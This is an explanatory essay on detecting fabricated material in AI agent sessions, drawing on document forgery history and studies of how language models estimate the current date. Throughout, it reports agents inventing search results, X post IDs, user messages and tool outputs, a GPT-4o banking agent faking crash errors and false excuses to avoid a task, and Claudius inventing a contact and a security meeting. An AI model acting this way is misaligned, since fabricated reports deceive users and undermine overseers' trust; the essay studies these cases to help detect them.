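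In a more recent case, the earliest possible date for a document was less firm than it first appeared. In 2017, Pakistani investigators were investigating expensive London flats linked to the family of Nawaz Sharif, then the prime minister. His daughter, Maryam Nawaz, produced a trust deed dated February 2006 as evidence that she was only a trustee, not an owner. The deed was in Calibri, the default font in Microsoft Word 2007. Robert Radley, a British document examiner, reported that Calibri had not been commercially available until the end of January 2007, almost a year after the deed's supposed date.

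The defence replied that Calibri had existed before it went on sale. In court, Radley accepted that developers and testers could get it with pre-release versions of Windows from 2005. The font was therefore available before February 2006, so it no longer proved that the deed was false. Lucas de Groot, who designed Calibri, said that someone could in theory have used it in 2006 but that this was very unlikely.

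The dispute then depended on how many people had the font at the time, and how likely one of them was to use it for a legal document. Word 2007, by contrast, used Calibri by default, so someone typing a deed after the launch could easily have used it by accident. The font was still strong evidence against the deed, but it was no longer conclusive. An anti-corruption court convicted Maryam Nawaz in 2018, and the Islamabad High Court acquitted her in 2022.

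### When a genuine document looks wrong

Some of the worst inconsistencies appear in genuine documents. Medieval charters sometimes place a king in one town on a day when other evidence places him in another, and many historians once took this as a sign of forgery. In the 1870s the historian Julius Ficker offered a different explanation. A charter often records both the king's decision and the writing of the document, which could happen weeks or months apart.

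Suppose a king makes a grant at Mainz in May and a clerk writes the charter at Worms in July. If the clerk gives the place of the grant but the date of writing, the charter seems to put the king in Mainz in July. The place and the date are both correct, but they describe different events. Ficker's explanation cleared many charters of suspicion. It also made inconsistent dates less useful as evidence of forgery, because examiners had to consider how the chancery had produced each charter.

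Calendars cause similar problems. For centuries, Pisa and Florence both began the year on 25 March, but they counted from different starting points, so notaries writing on the same day in the two cities would have given years that differed by one. England also began its year on 25 March until 1752, so English records from the time date the execution of Charles I to 30 January 1648, while historians now put it in 1649.

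Different calendars could even give a reply an earlier date than the letter it answered. France adopted the Gregorian calendar in 1582, but England kept the older Julian one, which was ten days behind in the seventeenth century. A letter that left Paris on 20 May 1650 and took four days to reach London would have arrived on 14 May by the English calendar. A reply written that day would have been dated six days before the original letter.

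Copyists added errors of their own, and Valla attacked several of them in his treatise. In his copy of the Donation, the people who approved the decree were already subject to the Roman church. He asked how people could vote to become subject to a church that already ruled them. Boba shows that the oldest texts describe them as subject to the emperor, so the impossible sequence arose in copying. In another passage, Valla's copy had a word for people who sleep together, and he accused the forger of giving the pope harlots. According to a note in the Project Gutenberg text, a better version of the Donation has a word for guards instead.

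Boba goes further and argues that most of the Donation's contents are plausible for the fourth century. He is right that Valla used a bad copy and sometimes gave Roman words the meanings they had in his own time. For instance, Valla understood *princeps* as a sovereign ruler, although in the fourth century it could mean the head of a group of clerks. But correcting these mistakes does not make the Donation genuine, because its full text contains even more eighth-century usages than Valla's copy, and its date is still impossible.

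An examiner can also mistake a genuine early usage for a later one. The Donation allows the clergy to become patricians. Valla objected that people under Constantine were patricians by birth, and that books mentioning patrician as a title rulers could grant describe later times. But the Greek historian Zosimus, writing around 500, credits Constantine with creating this honour, and modern historians agree that Constantine granted it to a few men. Valla assumed that because he knew of no such grants under Constantine, there were none. Some language models make the same kind of error when they treat real news as fiction.

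Valla could also be too trusting. To show what Constantine had really given the church, he quoted a letter from Pope Melchiades, Sylvester's predecessor, which he accepted because it supported his case. According to another note in the Project Gutenberg text, the letter is as obvious a forgery as the Donation.

### How a forger differs from a language model

An investigator can apply much of this to an agent's session. If a message that supposedly arrived at nine o'clock mentions a file the agent created at noon, either the time or the message is wrong. A summary is like a medieval copy because its writer may have changed a true statement or combined the dates of two events. Ficker's distinction also applies, because an approval and the note recording it may have different dates.

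Comparing a doubtful message with genuine ones is less reliable. Kujau had to find out what Hitler's handwriting looked like, and the Donation's forger needed to know how an emperor wrote, but a model in a long session may already have hundreds of real messages in its context to imitate. The false message in the Cursor case had the same kind of header as the real ones, so comparing their form, as Mabillon did with documents, would not have exposed it.

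A forger picks a period, studies it and tries to remove anything that could give him away. The reported agent cases look more like a model filling a gap with likely text. The agent that invented a malicious email immediately told its owner about it, and therealjhuber's agent checked its own false claim and withdrew it. Neither agent was protecting a deception. An agent's invention may contain no wrong date simply because it contains no date, as in Dwyer's examples.

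Historians can also ask who stood to gain from a forgery. Coleman thinks the Donation gave legal backing to power the papacy was already taking over from the emperors in Italy. This helps explain why and when it was forged. No one gained from the invented email, so motive would have been little help in tracing it.

A forger usually writes after the supposed date of the document, so his errors tend to be details that are too recent. An agent may make the opposite error. It often invents a message that supposedly arrived today, but most of its knowledge comes from training data that ended months or years earlier. If that knowledge affects the date or the details, they are more likely to be too old. Details that are too old are weaker evidence of invention, because old things stay in use. Nobody in 315 could have named Constantinople as a principal see, but a real user in 2026 can easily mention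 a price from 2024 or paste in an old email.

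## How does a language model place itself in time?

Whether an agent's invented details tend to be too old depends on which period the model treats as the present. Researchers call the model's stated or implied estimate of the date its temporal self-location. This estimate comes from the model's context or its training, which can imply different dates. *Re-Search*, a November 2026 study that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, lists the model's training cutoff as August 2025, fifteen months earlier.

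### Estimating a cutoff from a model's behaviour

Developers often publish a training cutoff, but a model's knowledge can thin out well before it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested this with monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. The researchers measured each version's perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts a text better, and took the month with the lowest score as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The open model RedPajama had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, yet it best predicted versions from 2019. Recent collections of web pages contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles, and over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023.

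News questions can also show where a model's knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) put 1,713 questions about events since 2021 to a range of models and looked for dates at which their scores suddenly dropped. Grok-4's scores dropped in late 2024, which matches the cutoff that its developer, xAI, declares. But when asked for its cutoff, Grok-4 gave November 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its scores dropped.

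Some models have no single cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and close to 0 on later ones. Refusals complicate these estimates, because developers train some models to decline questions about recent events even when the training data covers those events.

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) estimated where 12 models place the present without testing their knowledge of facts. They had each model rate how similar pairs of years were, then looked for the years it distinguished most sharply from their neighbours, on the theory that such distinctions are finest near the present. The clearer estimates ranged from 2010 for a Llama model to 2024 for GPT-4o, but Li and colleagues warn that other factors influence them.

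A model may also have recent knowledge that it doesn't use by default. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found that models with training data up to about 2022 mostly answered from knowledge of earlier years. The paper also explored ways to adjust a model to a chosen year, called temporal alignment.

### The year implied by verb tense

These methods mostly estimate what a model knows. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to find out which year a model treats as the present, using one test based on grammar and one based on direct questions.

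In the first test, a model receives the words "In 1960 there" and assigns a probability to each possible next word. "Was" and "were" put 1960 in the past, while "is", "are" and "will" put it in the present or future. The researchers group present and future together because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events. They repeat the test for every year in a range. The associative year is the first year *y* for which the present and future forms are together more probable than the past forms:

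p_y(was) + p_y(were) < p_y(is) + p_y(are) + p_y(will)

The table below shows the calculation with made-up probabilities.

| Words the model receives | "was" + "were" | "is" + "are" + "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2022 there | 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72 | 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.21 |
| In 2023 there | 0.38 + 0.17 = 0.55 | 0.18 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.38 |
| In 2024 there | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.28 + 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.62 |

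The past tense leads for 2023 and loses for 2024, so this model's associative year is 2024, although it has never stated a date.

The researchers applied the test to 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. On average, the associative year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was a year late in one. Cheng and colleagues' method had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models, but they designed it to find which version of Wikipedia most closely matches what a model learned, so a difference from the overall cutoff is not always a mistake.

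Adding a month to the test words reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. It also produced one very bad estimate, January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, whose training data ends in December 2023.

The associative year seems to come from simple patterns in the training text. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data behind its OLMo2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples from each of the two stages of pre-training. The counts alone implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. OLMo2-7B moved in the same direction, from 2022 to 2024, and the smaller OLMo2-1B moved from 2021 to 2023. (The numbers in the names give each model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.)

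The associative year may therefore be only a learned link between numbers and verb forms, not a general sense of the present. Another of the paper's experiments supports this reading. The researchers replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Olympics took place in 2026, but the OLMo2 models favoured the past tense for them, as they did for every other event in the test. Such a link still affects what a model writes. If an agent working in 2026 continues "In 2024 there" with "will", it has failed to use the date.

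### The year a model states

The second test uses ten direct prompts for the year, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The declarative year is the average answer, rounded to a whole year.

Base models answer inconsistently when asked the year. OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts. Its next stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. After that, it answered 2023 for every prompt.

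To find out what had changed, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without the examples that contained numbers of 1000 or more. The model still gave a consistent year, but it was 2021. In other versions, they shifted every year in the examples by a fixed number, and the declarative year moved by almost exactly that amount. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to give one answer, and the years in the examples influenced which one.

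In everyday use, a model that states today's date has often read it in its input. Many open models come with chat templates, the code that turns a conversation into the model's input. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) describes how some of these templates insert the current date automatically. Companies that host models may do the same. In a test for *Dating the Model* (2026), Qwen3 gave the current date through the service OpenRouter with an empty system prompt and no internet access, so the provider must have supplied it. A model can also reject a date it receives, as Gemini 3 did in November 2025 when a user told it the year.

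A date in the prompt can affect answers that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, varying only the date in the prompt, between 2024 and 2026. From one date to another, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Models therefore respond to the date in their prompt, but they don't necessarily use it correctly.

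### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Van Adrichem and colleagues found signs that different mechanisms produce the associative and declarative years in OLMo2-7B. They had looked for a single internal estimate of the present, which might have explained why the two years are close together after fine-tuning.

To test how a model chooses verb tense, researchers ran it on pairs of prompts with different years. They copied a small part of its internal activity from one run into the other and checked whether the tense changed to match. Between layers 4 and 22, they found a single direction in the activity at the year's last token that controlled the tense. Copying a randomly chosen direction gave the intended tense in only 14% of cases, which is the share in which the tense should have stayed the same. In the early layers, the direction also worked with four-digit numbers from arithmetic problems,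 so it may represent numbers that look like years at that point.

To test how the model states the year, the researchers switched off parts of it and measured how the probability of its answer changed. The parts that mattered depended on the prompt's wording, such as "What is the current year?" or "Current year:". The first word often had the most influence, even when it had nothing to do with time. In the verb test, switching off parts consistently had the largest effects at the year and at the final word of the prompt.

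This makes a single shared mechanism less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study covered one model and did not repeat the copying experiment for the stated year.

### Changing one year without the other

If different mechanisms produce the two years, changing one might not change the other. van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on versions of OLMo2-1B. Their simplest method was a system prompt such as "The current year is 1988". In a version fine-tuned with such prompts, the declarative year matched the target for 94.6% of 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. The associative year matched for only 1.7% and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

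They also tried fine-tuning on examples with shifted years, and weight editing, which directly changes a small part of what a model has learned. The table shows results for five of the eight target years they used to compare the methods. Each cell gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

| Target | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at verb tense |
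|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning moved the declarative year to within a year of every target, but the associative year matched its target exactly only for 2029. Each kind of weight edit changed the year it was aimed at and barely affected the other. Edits aimed at verb tense brought the associative year to within six years of all eight targets.

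The 2029 row is the closest to a working agent's situation, because the real date is usually at most a few years after the agent's training cutoff. For 2029, the system prompt produced the right year on both tests. The 1.7% success rate counts only exact matches, and most of the 351 targets were decades away from the cutoff. The rate therefore shows that a prompt can't move this model's associative year very far, but it doesn't measure how often a prompt would work for a date one or two years after training.

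Nine other models, from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, gave mixed results. When the system prompt gave a year, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated it correctly every time. The associative year matched it for 53.3% of targets with Qwen3.5-27B, the highest share of any model, but for only 1.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma 3 4B did better on verb tense (39.9%) than on the direct question (23.1%), the opposite of the main result.

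Model size had no consistent effect in this sample, so it is hard to predict how larger models would behave. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much bigger. Many of them also reason in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to take the date into account.

### Outdated facts in small and large models

An invented email is more likely to contain a wrong name or software version than a wrong verb. A test of such facts is therefore more relevant here, and van Adrichem and colleagues report one in an appendix. They asked the OLMo2 models for the most recent example of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their training cutoff for 4% of prompts, gave a real but older answer for 81%, and made one up for the rest. After fine-tuning, the models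 declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the current answer to 25%. A fact that these models present as the latest may therefore have been out of date even at their training cutoff.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found a similar tendency in much more capable models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, so an address in the former Bình Dương province is now in Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province various old addresses were in. At least 20 models usually gave the new province when the question mentioned the reform, so they knew about it. Without that reminder, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers.

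Even with today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers when written reasoning was turned off. When the date came in an earlier message or a tool result, as it might for an agent, 69–99% of answers were out of date. Of six models that had a tool for checking the date but weren't told to use it, five never did.

Putting the date inside the question worked better, as in "As of [month and year], which province is this in?" *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) suggests a possible reason. A year in a question changes how the model internally represents the thing being asked about, in a way that favours the answer for that year.

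Reasoning also helped, which is the best evidence that the problem may shrink in current models. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. When the date was in the system prompt instead, Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 90% of its answers, but GPT-6 and Kimi K3 gave only the old one in 70–78% of theirs, even with reasoning.

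Phan and Nguyen designed these date experiments after seeing their main results, and they ran each model once per setting on 80 questions. The old addresses in the questions may also have encouraged old answers. When the questions used a ward's new name, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers. The 2025 reform was also recent, so most of the training text about these places probably described the old map.

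*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found a much rarer preference for old facts. It tested four open models on cases where they could produce the newer fact when given a hint about the time. The models preferred the older fact in only 4–10% of these cases.

### A prediction about invented details

These results suggest that an agent with the right date in its context may state that date correctly and still invent details that fit its training period. This is an inference, since none of the experiments examined messages or tool results that an agent had invented.

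Suppose an agent's system prompt gives the date as 9 November 2026, and the agent invents an email from a supplier. It can copy that date into the header, as the agent in the Cursor case may have done. But the body might describe a software version from early 2025 as the latest, because nothing in the context gives the current version. An investigator who checked only the header would miss the anachronism.

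The prediction is weakest when the details come from the context, because those details would be as current as the session. When Claude invented an email that mentioned one of its owner's projects, that detail probably came from the context.

A direct test would give an agent the same task several times, changing only the date in its prompt, and include a fault that tends to make agents invent details, such as an empty tool result. People who didn't know which date the agent had received would then estimate the period the invented details came from. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) uses part of this design to study agents that resume a conversation after a break. It keeps the user's request the same while changing the date, and varies whether the agent receives the date directly or has to look it up.

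The prediction would hold for an agent if its invented details stayed in the training period whatever the date in the prompt. It would fail if the details became more recent as that date did, or if they were usually current, for instance because the agent looked up recent facts before writing.

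## What dates does invented material carry?

On 30 April 2026, an AI agent reported nonexistent posts from the social network X. Its job was to find new bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people for discovering security flaws. Over two hours it produced six batches of leads, with quotations and an ID number for each post. It described one batch as "live, last 7d", but the ID numbers in that batch corresponded to October 2024.

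*Detecting fabricated tweet IDs from LLM agents*, by Dutch AI Agents, describes an agent that was told it had real-time access to X, although the surrounding software never gave the model a search tool. Every post the agent reported was therefore an invented search result. The authors describe themselves as two autonomous coding agents, one running on Claude and one on GPT, that sell tutorials and bug fixes for cryptocurrency. Their account is the only evidence of what happened, but they print three of the invented tweet IDs, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

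### The time inside a post's number

X identifies each post by a 64-bit number called a snowflake. WS-DL, a research group that studies web archives, explains the format in *Reverse TweetedAt* (2026). One bit is unused, the next 41 hold the time of creation in milliseconds, and the last 22 identify the machine that issued the number and the number's place in that machine's sequence. Recovering the time takes two steps:

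1. Shift the number right by 22 bits, which removes the machine and sequence data. This is the same as dividing by 4,194,304 and dropping the remainder.
2. Add 1,288,834,974,657. X counts milliseconds from 4 November 2010, and this converts the result to milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual starting point for computer clocks.

The first invented number was 1845678901234567890:

1845678901234567890 ÷ 4,194,304 = 440,044,141,110 (remainder dropped)

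440,044,141,110 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,728,879,115,767

The result is 14 October 2024, 04:11:55 UTC, about 18 months before the week when the post supposedly appeared. Dutch AI Agents print 13 October for this number, although their own formula gives 14 October. It was still 13 October in California, but their script uses UTC. The other two numbers give 20:50:48 and 13:29:20 on 13 October.

The time encoded in a genuine post's number should match the time displayed, after allowing for time zones. WS-DL wanted to trace a deleted post by Randy Hillier, a Canadian politician, from a screenshot that gave the time as 9:41 PM on 19 February 2022. The post's number decodes to 02:41:02 UTC on 20 February, which was 9:41 PM on 19 February in Ontario. Because a screenshot doesn't show its time zone, WS-DL allow 26 hours on either side when they search for a post, but time zones can't explain a difference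 of 18 months.

The first few digits of a post's number largely determine its date. All three invented numbers begin with 1845, followed by digits that count upwards from 6, 5 and 4 respectively. Any 19-digit number that begins with 1845 falls between 12 and 15 October 2024. A post from the last week of April 2026 would have a number beginning with 2047, 2048 or 2049. The model probably learned the opening digits from links to posts in its training data and filled in the rest.

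This fits the prediction that invented details tend to come from a model's training period even when the model has the current date. The agent apparently had the date, because it later remarked in Dutch that it was ignoring "2026 sim-tijd" (simulated 2026 time) in favour of real data. Dutch AI Agents did not name the model, but the software was built to use xAI's interface, and Grok-4, an xAI model, has less knowledge of news from late 2024 onward. One incident with an unnamed model is still weak evidence for the prediction.

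### What each check caught

Dutch AI Agents now check the length of every reported post's number, the time the number encodes, and whether its digits form a suspicious pattern.

| Batch | Invented numbers | Check that caught them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Five to ten digits, such as 12345 and 1789456123 | Length |
| 4 | 19 digits, encoding October 2024 | Time |
| 5 | A counting sequence in the middle of the number | Digit pattern |
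| 6 | Not described | Not stated |

The numbers in the fourth batch would also have failed the pattern check. The authors describe the third batch inconsistently, first listing it among the short numbers and later saying it contained long counting sequences.

The length check also partly checks the date. Before November 2010, X (then Twitter) numbered its posts in order. WS-DL's *TweetedAt* (2019) found posts from that period with numbers from 20 to 29,700,859,247. A number like 12345 is therefore the right length for a post from 2006 but far too short for one from last week. The decoding formula doesn't work on these early numbers, and would place every short number in the table within half a second of each other on 4 November 2010. For posts that old, WS-DL estimate the time from 2,362 posts with known dates, with an average error of about an hour.

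An investigator also has to know which service a number came from. Discord, Instagram and Mastodon use similar numbers but count from different starting dates, according to EpochConverter's *Snowflake ID timestamps on Discord, X/Twitter, Instagram, Mastodon and others*. The same invented number would give a date in December 2028 if read as a Discord identifier.

The pattern check, which doesn't involve time, rejects a number with six identical digits in a row, or seven that count up or down. If the digits of genuine numbers were random, about one in 7,000 would fail by chance. Dutch AI Agents report no false alarms, but they don't say how many genuine posts they have checked.

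A wrong date is in one respect weaker evidence of invention than a counting sequence, because a real post's number can also fail the time check. An agent with a working search tool could find a real post from October 2024 and wrongly call it recent. The agent had no search tool on 30 April, so this could not have happened then. To a reader who didn't know that, the counting digits would have been the better reason to suspect invention.

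### A letter that hexadecimal does not have

Some invented details are impossible at any date. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), by Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo of J.P. Morgan, describes an early test of a banking agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent could not give out billing information until the user had entered a one-time password. After it resisted several attempts to get around this rule, the user wrote that "the LLM connection will die" unless the agent gave in.

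The agent answered with what looked like a Python error message. When the user asked whether the error was real, the agent sent another, and it sent a third after a request for payment details. Then the user offered to enter the password, and the agent carried on as normal. Rodríguez and colleagues report that no such errors had occurred in the system.

Each message included a memory address, a number that shows where a running program has stored something. The three addresses were 0x1eaw709cce0, 0x1eaw8365e80 and 0x1eaw706e0c0. The "0x" prefix marks a hexadecimal number, which uses only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. All three contain a "w", so Python cannot have produced them in this form. Rodríguez and colleagues print the same addresses in their introduction and in the full transcript, but don't comment on the "w".

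The imitation was otherwise good. The messages have the same format as those of tenacity, a common Python library for retrying failed operations. The addresses share their first few characters, as addresses within one program often do, and end in 0, as addresses usually do. If the model had written a 7 instead of the "w", a reader could not have told from the text that the messages were false.

This was a single uncontrolled test, and the fake crash did not happen again in the researchers' later experiments. Someone could also have altered the addresses before publication, perhaps to hide the originals. But if the transcript is accurate, the "w" is better evidence than a wrong date, because a slow clock or an old document can't explain it.

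### Inventions with no time in them

The later experiments produced many inventions that this kind of check would miss. Rodríguez and colleagues gave GPT-4o rules that prevented it from helping a customer and gradually ruled out the honest ways of saying so. In one session, its instructions mentioned only that the customer's records were loading, but the agent blamed an "audit restriction" and then a slow hand-off between the records system and a billing module, neither of which existed. The agent made such inventions in six of eight 60-turn sessions. The researchers designed the sessions to provoke them and tested only this one model, so the figure is weak evidence of how often newer models invent things in ordinary use.

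These excuses contain almost nothing to compare with a calendar. One agent reported a "timeout after 30s", which is a duration without a starting time. An investigator could refute it only by finding that no request had gone out. Another agent, playing a human resources assistant, blamed a backlog from end-of-month processing. That excuse would look odd in the middle of a month, though a large backlog might last that long.

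False user messages often carry no date either, such as "Please deploy" in Dwyer's case. An invented detail can also be specific but undated. For a time, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.

Other inventions take their details from the session itself. When therealjhuber's agent first reported an attack that hadn't happened, it said the malicious text had appeared while it was reading ios/IOS_BUILD_AND_DEPLOY.md. That file is really in the project, so its name couldn't be an anachronism. The later version of the story quoted a command that would have made Git, the program that tracks changes to code, skip its usual checks. That command has worked for well over a decade, so it wasn't an anachronism either. therealjhuber advises distrusting oddly precise details when an agent is confused, but some of the precise details here were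 real.

People can find such inventions convincing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 33,583 records of 13 agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The agents reported results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5% of records, depending on the model. The main cause was that the software let a model write a tool call and its final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the tool. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do this less often.

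Gurram also had three people judge a sample of answers against short descriptions of the tasks. Of the 85 answers that a stricter automatic check could assess, eight described a plausible result even though the agent had run no tool, and most of the judges accepted these eight as correct. The judges had no tool output to compare the answers with. Many of the simulated tasks involved an appointment or a forecast, and the user's request often gave the date, so an agent that made up a confirmation could repeat that date.

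### Copying the date from the context

*HoneyGPT* (2024) describes a honeypot, a decoy computer that attracts attackers so that researchers can watch them. ChatGPT plays the computer and invents a response to each command. An attacker might enter "uptime", which shows the current time and how long a machine has been running. The designers needed these times to be believable, but ChatGPT had no way to look up the time, so they put the current time and the time of the last restart in its prompt. The invented output can therefore show the correct time.

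A working agent often has the same information. The false message in the Cursor case had a plausible date, which the model may have copied from the labels on real messages. If it copied a whole header unchanged, two messages in the log would have the same time. An investigator could look for this, but it would be a weak sign, because people do send two messages within a minute. In a later reply on the same page, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, the staff wrote that they were still tracking the false messages after improving how the software handles interrupted replies.

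Invented material can also carry dates taken from real data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with faulty tools, some of which returned only part of the data. DeepSeek made things up less often than the other models in the study, but it still did so in 27.2% of the runs with partial data. A monitor could detect inventions that conflicted with the tools' output, but it largely missed those that built on truncated data, because they were based on data the agent had really received. If a tool returns the first half of a list of orders from 3 May, an agent that invents the second half can copy the correct date from the first.

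### The shopkeeper's April Fools' joke

An agent can do more than copy the date. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge and baskets for stock and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Willison quotes the start of its instructions: "You are the owner of a vending machine."

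On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to the company's security staff.

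Claudius then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff supposedly told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fools' joke, to believe it was a real person. The meeting never happened, and nobody had planned a joke. Claudius gave the puzzled employees the joke as its explanation and went back to running the shop.

None of the inventions in Anthropic's account has a wrong date. Andon Labs staff knew that Sarah didn't exist, the address belonged to a cartoon, and a program with no body could not have visited anyone. The invented meeting fits the calendar because Claudius built it around the real date. Anyone who later read the notes would have found a dated explanation for two days of strange behaviour.

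The only problem with the story's timing is that the trouble began on 31 March, the day before April Fools' Day, though a joker could have made the change a day early. The date itself might also have helped set off the blazer episode, because a model's training data includes many April Fools' jokes, but it wouldn't explain Sarah, whom Claudius had invented the previous afternoon.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It mentions that parts of the set-up were deceptive, such as telling Claudius it was using email when it was really using Slack. Anthropic later gave the shop newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. *Project Vend* (2025), its follow-up report that December, describes new mistakes but no second episode of this kind. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell which of them helped, if any did.

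### Which details can give a date away

Invented material shows its date mainly when the model has to supply something that changes over time and isn't in the context. The table lists some common kinds of content. Apart from the first and fourth rows, it is mostly inference, because no study has compared the dates in different kinds of invented material.

| Invented content | Likely to show a wrong date? | Reason |
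|---|---|---|
| A number that encodes a time, such as an X post number | Yes | The digits have to match the right moment |
| A software version or price | Sometimes | The model may give one from its training period |
| A reference to current events or the "latest" product | Sometimes | News changes quickly, but the agent may have looked it up |
| A message header | Rarely, if the context contains real ones | The model can copy the date |
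| A project or file name | Rarely | The name comes from the session |
| A short instruction or approval | No | It may contain nothing that changes with time |

Encoded times are the most useful because a guess is very unlikely to be right. Of all the 19-digit numbers that X's post ID format had reached by 30 April 2026, only about one in 400 encoded a time in the previous seven days. A model could improve its chances by copying the opening digits of a recent post's ID from its context, but the agent in that case had no search results to copy.

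Some identifiers include the time they were created, such as the standard ones in the database program MongoDB and version 7 of the UUID, a widely used format for unique labels. Many others contain no usable time. Version 4 UUIDs are random, and Git identifies each saved change by a string calculated from its contents, which nobody can turn back into a date. A search that finds no matching record could still expose an invented identifier of this kind, but the identifier contains no date to check.

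In *Native {{now}} or timestamp variable for filenames (like migrations)?*, a programmer describes having Cursor create files that record changes to a database. The file names should have begun with the current time, but Cursor used outdated or seemingly random times, such as 20230101000000 (midnight on 1 January 2023). The files were real even though Cursor made up the date, so a made-up date in a file name doesn't prove that the file was invented.

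An old version number or news item is weaker evidence of invention than an encoded time, because genuine messages contain them too. It is stronger evidence if the message announces a year-old event as upcoming.

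## Why do genuine sessions contain wrong dates and impossible sequences?

A wrong date often belongs to something real, such as the files that Cursor created but named with made-up times. Agents pick up old dates from the software that starts them, the pages they read and the notes they keep. Impossible sequences usually have other causes, such as clocks that are out of sync and the way software writes its logs.

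### Sessions that outlast their date

On 23 June 2026, a Cursor user asked an agent in Japanese to process "today's" documents. The user kept each day's documents in a folder named after the date, and the agent opened the folder for 22 June. According to the bug report, *Agent interprets「今日」from chat summary instead of current session date* (2026), Cursor had told the agent it was Monday 22 June, and a summary of earlier work pointed to the same folder. Cursor's staff replied that a chat keeps the date it receives at the start, even if it continues into the next day. The user's request was real, and Cursor, not the agent, supplied the wrong date.

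Claude Code also gives the model the date only once, at the start of a session, according to the programmer Kubiak in *Claude is blind to time. Here's the fix Anthropic didn't ship*. If someone leaves a session open for a week, the model's date could therefore be a week behind. On another page of Cursor's forum, *Agent doesn't know what day it is*, someone replies that Cursor doesn't pass the current date and time to the agent at all. The two Cursor accounts may describe different versions of the software.

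Some people leave sessions open for a long time. The programmer Willison (2026) had 11 Claude Code sessions in April 2026. He often leaves such sessions for an hour, a day or longer, and he estimated that he spent more time in these old sessions than in new ones.

An agent can also lose its earlier reasoning when a user resumes an old session. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete this reasoning once if the user had been away for more than an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. An agent in that state could easily contradict its own earlier work, even though every message it had received was real.

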